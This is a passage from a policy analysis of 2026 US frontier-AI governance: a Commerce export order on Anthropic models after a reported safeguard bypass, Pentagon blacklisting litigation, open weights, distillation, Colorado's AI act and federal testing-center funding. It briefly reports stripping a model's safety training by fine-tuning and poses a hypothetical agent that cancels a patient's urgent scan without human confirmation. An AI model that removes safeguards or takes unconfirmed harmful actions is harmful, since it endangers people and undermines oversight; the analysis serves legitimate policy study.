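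Access came back in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let certain American organizations use Mythos 5 again, writing that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks they "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

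Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a stricter filter, which also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important models, prompt notice of serious safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### A letter instead of a rule

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a license to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they did not review this letter. Kessler said that a letter creating a license requirement does not need their approval.

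The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. If a German engineer in Oregon reads her employer's controlled chip designs, the employer is treated as having exported them to Germany. The rule exempts lawful permanent residents.

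Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- An export regulation lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.
- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

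Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what such users would do with them.

The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Russians alike. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for worrying about diversion, but it knows of no earlier case in which this provision supported a license requirement for every foreigner, regardless of purpose. Chip smuggling suggests one reason for a worldwide rule, since a Chinese agency could open an account through a company in a friendly country. But the agency could also use an American front company, which the order did not cover.

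In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that Congress requires by statute for controls on emerging technology. Kessler's July reply to the House committee, as S&P Global reports it, was about "is informed" letters in general, so it did not settle whether Commerce could skip that process.

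### Weights, answers and access

To require a license for using a model, Commerce has to show that the user receives an export. Three things might count as that export.

**The weights** fit export law best. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them "the actual technology item itself". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving a foreign employee access to weights is probably a release. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect some of Anthropic's researchers and almost none of its users.

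Even this theory has a gap. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a missile or a chip. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any such item.

Customers do receive the model's answers. Rozenshtein argues that if Fable 5 wrote instructions for using controlled hacking software, the text might count as information necessary to use a controlled item. Sending it to a foreigner would then be an export, just as emailing the same instructions would be.

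This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with hacking. To ban all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest, which is a disputed technical question. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's order was about the models and did not mention individual answers. Future answers also do not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

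The order restricted **mere access** to the model, and that kind of restriction has the weakest legal support. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology and that "merely seeing an item briefly" may not be enough. A Fable 5 customer sends a question and gets a reply, without seeing the weights, design or source code. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not in itself an export. The House evidently agreed, since it had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend the law to remote use.

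Commerce's best reply is that a customer can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it.

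The analogy helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export. Distillation may also be easier than reconstructing source code. But distillation requires many answers, so it would be a better reason to limit suspiciously heavy use than to ban a Canadian lawyer who asks ten questions a day.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein called Commerce's authority plausible on June 15, before the letter was public, and had to guess whether Commerce was controlling the model's weights, its answers or access to it. The essay called the legal fit strained after the letter had been published. Both doubt that remote use is an export, and Commerce's case in the letter depends largely on the claim that it is.

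Other laws would not obviously have worked better. Sanctions law reaches remote use more easily than export law does, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Harvard essay notes that Congress barred the use of sanctions law against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion had built its product on Fable 5. It argued that Commerce had gone beyond what the export statute allows, according to the legal news service MLex (*Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no judge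 ruled on Commerce's theory.

Commerce can therefore try the theory again. Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS could restrict models whose developers bypassed the process in EO 14409, S&P Global reported. But five months after the order, BIS wrote its rule on remote access to computing power as a control on chip shipments, which suggests officials were not confident that they could regulate remote use directly as an export.

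### What the order assumed about the industry

To obey the order without cutting off Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know its users' nationality, and it said it had no reliable way to check this in real time. A developer may know customers' billing addresses and where they connect from, but neither reveals citizenship. When another company builds a product on the model, the model's developer may not know who the final users are. Heron's developer, for example, might see only the account of a hospital supplier, not the nurses who use the supplier's software.

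Companies could collect identity documents, as banks do, if they had time to prepare. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they now need such controls. Identity checks would add cost and require companies to collect sensitive data about millions of people, and a determined spy could still borrow an American's account.

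Officials may have known that Anthropic could comply only by blocking Fable 5 for everyone. In Transformer's view, they did know, and a full block was what they wanted. One official told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which supports that reading. If it is right, officials used an export rule to carry out a domestic recall, for which they had no clear statute, rather than misjudging the industry.

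The order also made no exception for Anthropic's foreign staff. Frontier developers recruit researchers worldwide, and Rozenshtein warned that the ban might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. Covering employees was normal for an export control, and chip companies routinely get deemed-export licenses for foreign engineers. But a chip company can usually apply before an engineer starts work, while Anthropic had to comply the same evening. Lutnick's letter of June 26, two weeks after the order, exempted the company's foreign employees for Mythos 5.

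The central factual dispute is still how dangerous the reported weakness was. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying it allowed "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called it minor and said that other companies' models could do the same things without any bypass. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that every model it had tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce the most serious result.

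If that is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But Commerce published no evaluation to contradict them. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Officials still had a reason to worry. Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those abilities. A minor failure in the safeguards might lead someone to a worse one. That risk would support restricting Fable 5 while engineers investigated, even if the first reported failure was harmless. It does not explain why the order included Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards to selected partners.

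The two sides also had no agreed way to judge such a failure. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate how far a failure takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Based on Anthropic's test results, the June report would score low on the first measure. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, so that other developers would know whether their models met them.

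Defenders probably lost more than attackers. Mythos 5 was available only to people working on defense, so its withdrawal didn't hurt criminals unless they had stolen access. Just Security reports that many allied governments were relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Mythos 5 itself was only three days old, and Anthropic's other models stayed online, so some of those governments may have had an earlier version to fall back on. Lutnick's June 26 letter helped organizations that run and protect American infrastructure first, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners four days later.

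The damage to trust may last longer than the outage. A week before the order, the administration had insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. It then made Anthropic cut off allied governments. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, another former Trump adviser, called the move baffling because the administration had been loosening controls on chip sales to China.

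The administration was already fighting Anthropic under another law, which is largely why some critics suspected that officials wanted to punish the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order, writing that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Trump had praised Anthropic by then, so revenge is at most a partial explanation.

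### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Congress let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that pose a "supply chain risk," meaning that a hostile party might use their products to spy on or sabotage military systems. Anthropic had seemed an unlikely target, since the Pentagon had given it a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

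That fall, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

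On the afternoon of February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon issued formal designations under two statutes in early March, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

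Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, which rested mostly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery. The Pentagon's lawyers backed away from that claim, and both sides accepted that the company could not enter or alter the military's copy. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and its two restrictions were only promises in a contract.

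The memorandum treated Claude as if it were always an online service that its developer could change at will. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated for protected speech and had violated due process and the procurement statute. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

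The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the other statute. On September 25 it upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by a 2–1 vote. Two of the three judges had sounded skeptical of Anthropic in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model from doing authorized work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

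Katsas's reasoning fits the industry better than the backdoor theory does. A developer that can train the next version of a model to refuse certain tasks doesn't need access to the delivered one, and a customer would struggle to detect this by inspecting the weights. But every developer can do this, so the ability alone doesn't distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI or Google. Katsas thought Anthropic's conduct gave the Pentagon reason to fear it in particular. Lin saw no sign that the company would sabotage its own model, and noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract with it after calling it a threat.

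The Pentagon also had the simpler option of choosing another supplier. Nobody disputed that it could, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

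## What do rules miss when models are published, copied or built upon?

Anthropic could obey the June order within hours because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran only on servers that it or its partners controlled. If it had published the weights, other people's copies would have kept working. Export orders, checks before release and incident reports work best when one company can watch a model, correct it and withdraw it. No company can do all of that once the weights are public, a rival has trained a copy, or several firms have each built part of a product.

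### Weights that nobody can recall

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can get around an open-weight model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it. In 2023 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models this way for less than $200. A regulator's order to strengthen safeguards may improve the developer's next version, but it doesn't affect copies already in use.

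The danger depends on how good the best open models are, and they have improved quickly. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, 37 days after Anthropic's release of Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). K3 came just behind those two models on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that no Western open model could match K3 or China's GLM-5.2.

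Estimates of the gap vary a lot. American officials had taken comfort in figures of six to 12 months. After K3 came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, put the gap at three to five months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought it was close to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

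Moonshot's next release suggests that Fedasiuk declared the gap closed too soon. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that, on one index of progress, it matched an American closed model after 93 days. But Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, and by early December Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 or 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

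Open models are probably three to six months behind closed ones in general ability. The gap in dangerous abilities could be different, and a ranking of website designs does not measure it. GLM-5.2 earned less than half as many points as Anthropic's Mythos Preview in CAISI's browser-attack test, so open models may be further behind at hacking. None of these comparisons include closed developers' unreleased models.

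Suppose published models trail American closed models in hacking ability by six months. A safeguard on a closed model then keeps that ability from most criminals for about six months, until someone publishes a comparable model without the safeguard. Defenders can use that time to repair software, but officials can't treat the safeguard as permanent.

### Who can still intervene

Few people can run K3.1 Pro at home, but a criminal gang could afford to rent the chips to run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. The weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, renting them would cost $70 to $140 an hour. The gang would need less than 5% of the computing power that counts as "significant" under BIS's November rule on data centers.

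That leaves officials a few points of control. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints.

The best time to act is before publication, while one company still has the only copy. American law has mostly not regulated this stage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the January 2025 export rule covered some closed weights but broadly excluded published ones. The framework under EO 14409 also leaves out open models. Congress could require tests before an American company publishes weights. The First Amendment may apply, so Vagle (2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

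Such a law would apply to Meta but not to Moonshot. The government with power over the publication of the strongest open models is China's. Its officials have met leading technology companies to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Beijing could therefore stop the release of new Chinese open models without any decision in Washington, though models already published would stay available.

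American testers get a short warning. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro and offered it through an API 12 days before it published the weights. CAISI could not stop such a release, but it could use the time to test the model through the API and warn defenders.

After an open model is published, officials can turn to the companies that host it for customers who lack the hardware. A host can watch for misuse and drop a customer, much as a closed developer can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that don't work and recognize that firms providing access are often best placed to act. Relying on hosts seems right for casual misuse, but a skilled attacker can bypass them by renting bare machines and installing the model, although the rental company might notice something.

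A proposal in Washington would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, Lawfare reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said sanctions are an option. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. A rule based on a model's country of origin would be a poor fit for dangers that come from its capabilities, since it would exempt an equally capable American open model. Such a rule makes more sense for worries specific to China, such as censorship built into a model.

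Chips are the remaining point of control. The November rule may slow the training of the next Kimi model, but it will do little about the copies people have already downloaded.

### What open models are good for

Restricting open models would also have drawbacks. Most governments, universities and startups will never have the money to build a frontier model, according to Just Security. They can adapt an open one to local languages and laws. If Washington stopped American companies from publishing weights, many of these users would probably choose Chinese models.

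Open models also make it easier for small companies to compete and for defensive security tools to spread. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. Nobody can recall the weights, which makes open models hard to regulate but also means that users can't be cut off overnight the way Anthropic's customers were cut off in June. That gives foreign governments a good reason to prefer open models.

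A Tech Policy Press commentary calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like closed developers, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. The principle is sound, but the same duty would affect the two groups differently. A closed developer can fix a weak filter a week after release, while an open developer has to get the model right before publication, and so might have to test for longer or leave some dangerous material out of the training data.

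### Copies made by distillation

Distillation causes a similar problem for closed models. If Commerce ordered Heron's developer to withdraw Heron, a rival could still run a model it had already trained on Heron's answers. That model may also lack Heron's safeguards, because the rival can leave refusals out of the training data.

A developer whose model is distilled has little recourse under private law. The developer's terms of service can forbid customers from training competing models, but they bind only people who agreed to them, and a distiller may have used false names or bought the model's answers from someone else. Copyright is a weak alternative because American law generally protects only works with a human author.

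In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy paying customer. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill OpenAI's models.

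Both companies have an interest in making Chinese progress look like theft, and a count of exchanges does not show how much the student models learned. The effects of the companies' safeguards against distillation are better evidence. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. Increasingly effective safeguards have delayed it, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, Z.AI benefited considerably from the answers of American models.

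Z.AI kept making progress despite the delay. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

The safeguards that slowed Z.AI came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Washington has mostly discussed what to do. In July, Axios described very preliminary talks about restricting Chinese access to American models, perhaps with export controls, and found little agreement on what would work. Some officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. BIS's November rule could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027 by limiting the computing power Z.AI can rent, but it does not stop anyone from collecting answers from American models.

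A direct ban on distillation would have to cover only unauthorized copying, because developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and customers may do it with permission. To enforce the ban, officials would have to prove where a foreign company got its training data. Requiring API providers to check the identity of very heavy users might work better, though 24,000 accounts with 700 exchanges each might stay below any reasonable limit.

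### One canceled scan and four companies

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when nobody copies a model or breaks a contract. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to tidy its appointment list:

- Heron's developer supplies the model, which sometimes guesses when a record is incomplete. Its documentation warns against unsupervised medical use.
- A medical software supplier fine-tunes Heron on old records from clinics that canceled many duplicate bookings, so the agent becomes too ready to see duplicates.
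- A tool provider supplies the connection to the hospital's calendar. It lets an agent cancel any appointment without asking a person to confirm.
- The hospital turns off its own approval step on weekends to save staff time.

One Saturday, the agent mistakes a patient's urgent follow-up scan for a duplicate and cancels it. Doctors find her cancer four months late. Any of the four companies could have prevented this, and each can truthfully say its part would have done no harm without the others.

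The patient would probably sue the hospital first, because it owed her care and had removed the human check. She or the hospital might then sue the supplier that sold the finished product. The tool provider and Heron's developer would be harder to hold liable. Under a common rule in American product law, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component is defective or the company played a substantial part in building it into the product. Heron's developer would argue that it sold a general model with a clear warning. But if the supplier fine-tuned Heron on the developer's servers with the developer's help, a court might decide that the developer played a substantial part in that work.

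The evidence would also be scattered. The tool provider may have a record of the cancellation request, the supplier has the agent's instructions, and Heron's developer may have deleted its logs. If the developer has since updated Heron, the hospital may not be able to reproduce the mistake.

### How Colorado divides the duties

Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law for such chains. Its 2024 act imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog. Deployers are the organizations that use a system to make decisions about people. Legislators postponed the act, which never took effect, and the governor signed a narrower replacement on May 14, 2026. Companies must start to comply on January 1, 2027 (Braidwood, 2026), more than two and a half years after the governor signed the first version.

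Worries about overregulation led a bipartisan legislative committee to recommend changes to Colorado's AI Act, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new act drops the requirements for impact assessments and a risk management program. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, duties depend on whether a system materially influences a "consequential decision" in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care.

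The act would mostly not apply to the canceled scan, because it exempts hospitals and their contractors from most of its duties and does not count routine scheduling as a consequential decision. But the exemption does not cover employment, so it would not apply if the hospital used the same four-company arrangement to rank applicants for nursing jobs.

| Company | Part in the ranking | Position under the 2026 act |
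|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | Sells a general model; its terms forbid use in hiring | Probably no duties |
| Software supplier | Fine-tunes Heron to rank applicants | Developer: must document intended uses, known limits and types of training data, and give notice of important updates |
| Tool provider | Connects the system to applicants' files | Developer only if it designed or marketed the tool for such decisions |
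| Hospital | Rejects people partly because of the ranking | Deployer: must give notice, explain a rejection within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable |

Under the act, a company that substantially changes a system's purpose becomes its developer, and the earlier developer may no longer count as one. This fits the industry better than a rule that treats "the AI company" as a single firm. Changes to default settings and surrounding software can also count as important updates, so a company may have to give notice even if it left the model's weights unchanged.

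If a rejected nurse sues for discrimination, the court must divide fault among developers and deployers. Developers are liable only for uses they intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. Contracts generally can't shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to its customer or supplier. That matters for small buyers, who often have to accept a large vendor's terms. But the rule on dividing fault applies only to discrimination suits, so it would not help with the canceled scan.

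The act lets a general-purpose developer avoid duties largely by forbidding hiring decisions in its terms, even if it does little to enforce the ban. A fair defense is that Heron's developer can't document a hiring tool it doesn't know about. The act also doesn't require a hospital that discovers a fault to tell the supplier or Heron's developer, though developers must warn deployers.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties, and a company that can fix a violation usually gets 60 days to do so. Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first fiscal year and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

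In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed rules to fill part of the gap between developer and deployer. Its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would create a category called "midstream developer" for a company that builds someone else's covered system into its own product and sells the result. One example in the draft is an application built on another company's language model. The midstream developer would have to get the earlier developer's documents and pass them on. But if Heron's developer has no duty to write those documents, the midstream company may have little to pass on.

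Businesses say they still don't have enough time. An October draft kept the January 1 date, with only a promise that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind future enforcement. The Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the date companies must comply, or some other grace period. Companies can fairly complain if final rules arrive just before they must follow them. But they have known since 2024 that Colorado would regulate these decisions, and another year would bring the total delay to more than three and a half years.

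### Where development ends

The June 2026 House draft would have conflicted with Colorado's arrangement, because its three-year freeze covered state laws on developing AI models but, Roll Call reported, not laws on their use or deployment.

The hospital's duties to job applicants look like rules on use. The supplier's duty to describe its training data looks more like a rule on development, similar to the California training data law that the draft would displace. Colorado could answer that it regulates the sale of a hiring tool, not the making of a model. If Colorado lost that argument, the hospital's duties would shrink too, because the hospital must give rejected applicants some details about the system only to the extent that the developer has provided them.

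Post-training makes it harder to distinguish developing a model from using one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and Moonshot was clearly developing a model when it made the new version. The hospital's supplier uses similar methods on a much smaller scale when it fine-tunes Heron to rank nurses, but it sees itself as simply using Heron to make a product.

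Suppose the supplier has $20 million in annual revenue. If fine-tuning counts as development, the supplier could argue that the federal freeze bars states from regulating how it trains the model. It would also be exempt from the draft's main safety duties, which apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If fine-tuning counts as use, states could regulate it, but a developer might then describe its own post-training as use whenever that suited it.

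Methods on either side of the line can also produce the same behavior. The supplier could make Heron prefer applicants with recent experience by retraining it, or just by writing that preference into its instructions. The effect on a rejected nurse would be the same. Colorado's test, which is based on the finished system's purpose, handles this better than a test based on the engineering method used.

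### Can older law handle the last step?

Some critics of new AI laws think existing product and consumer law can handle harm from finished products. Their argument is good where the harm is visible and the defendant is easy to find. Courts have long divided blame among manufacturers, parts suppliers and careless users. A hospital can't escape a negligence claim by blaming its software. Colorado's act also expressly preserves product liability law and other existing remedies.

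Courts have also begun to apply these laws to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, whose chatbot a teenager had used before his suicide. The ruling came early in the case, and the parties later agreed to settle, so the case left open how a jury would judge such a product.

Older law is less effective when victims don't know that AI harmed them. A nurse who never hears back about a job has no reason to suspect the AI's ranking of applicants, so Colorado's requirement to explain rejections gives her information that a right to sue does not. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and few patients can afford experts to reconstruct what four companies' systems did.

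Open weights make the problem worse. Suppose the supplier replaces Heron with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has no contract with the hospital, sees none of its requests and is based in China, so an American patient would struggle to collect damages from it. The supplier and the hospital would carry nearly all the legal risk of a model that neither built. That would give them a strong reason to test it, but the patient may still go uncompensated if the supplier is at fault and too small to pay.

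## What staff, money, access and powers would close the gap?

Colorado's legislators assumed that 0.4 of a full-time employee could handle their new AI law. The federal testing center, CAISI, has 20 to 30 full-time staff, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The brief also lists 15 tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center, which leaves at most two people per task. The tasks range from testing models for chemical and biological dangers to organizing hackathons.

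Nearly everyone who writes about the center wants to expand its capacity, but money can buy only some of what it lacks. The table compares what the center has now with the main proposals. These come from the America First Policy Institute, the Institute for Progress (IFP, another Washington think tank), the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and two House bills, the FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9363. H.R. 9363 would put the center into law.

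| Need | What exists | What people propose |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 to 30 full-time staff | 184 staff (IFP); up to 15 experts on special pay (H.R. 9363) |
| Money | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | $20 million a year (H.R. 9363); $50–100 million (America First Policy Institute); $84 million (IFP) |
| Computing | Cloud servers; very little for classified work | 8% on top of staff costs (IFP); secure data centers with 100,000 H100s (America First Policy Institute) |
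| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements; up to 30 days under EO 14409 | Government staff inside the companies (IFP) |
| Power to demand information | FTC subpoenas; Defense Production Act surveys | Incident reports within 72 hours (FRONTIER Act) |
| Power to act | Export orders; purchasing terms | Emergency orders to suspend a model (FRONTIER Act) |
| Independence | No protection in statute | Assessors that developers do not pay (Federation of American Scientists) |

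### The bill to put the center into law

No statute establishes the center, so a Commerce secretary could close it. H.R. 9363, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, would establish it in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January if Congress does not pass it first.

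The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, less than the $27 million the president requested for 2027. An authorization provides no money by itself, and appropriators can give less.

Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment. He conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required" and hoped to have a better estimate before a floor vote. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted a higher figure but worried about the bill's chances. Part of the difficulty is that officials would rely on the center to learn how much work it takes to test a model properly, and it has too few people to find out.

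The bill would let the Commerce secretary hire technical experts outside the normal pay scale, for up to the vice president's official salary of roughly $290,000, but it allows only 15 of them. Read literally, the cap of 15 could also include the center's ordinary staff, because it covers everyone the secretary appoints under a subsection that also authorizes hiring those staff. The drafters almost certainly meant only the experts. Obernolte offered to remove the headcount cap but withdrew that amendment too, since nobody knew the right number.

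Under the bill, testing would stay voluntary, the center's director would have no regulatory or enforcement authority, and the section creating the center would expire after five years. If a company gives the center information, the bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate that company's related activities.

Aviation offers a precedent for such a promise. Since 1976, pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which generally agrees not to use the reports to punish them. People admit more to an office that cannot fine them, but the FAA can also send inspectors, while the AI center has little information beyond what companies choose to share. If H.R. 9363 had been law in June, Anthropic might have challenged Commerce's order by arguing that the order drew on information the company had given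 the center.

### What the money would buy

Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis worked out two budgets for the center in a May 2026 report for IFP. A "limited" center would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but would have little time to work with companies or other countries. An "equipped" center would cost $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and could do everything the Action Plan asks.

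The larger figure is easy to reconstruct. A later IFP report gives the equipped center 184 staff. Each costs about $351,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover other running costs. IFP adds 10% for further overhead, then 10% of the new total for contracts and 8% for computing:

184 × $351,360 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $84 million.

Computing gets only about $5.7 million of this. At $2 per chip-hour, that would keep about 325 H100s running all year, which looks low. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An attacker with a large budget can let a model keep trying for longer than a tester with a small budget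 can.

IFP itself called $84 million a minimum in August. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had just asked the government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI research, and IFP expected managing such an effort to take substantially more people and money.

Congress has offered much less. The 2026 spending deal gives NIST at least $55 million for AI research and lets it spend "up to" $10 million through the center, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. IFP counts $15 million a year by adding half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Biden's fiscal 2025 budget had proposed $50 million, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request*. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, but the Senate's spending bill for the Commerce Department was still a committee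 draft on November 12 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026).

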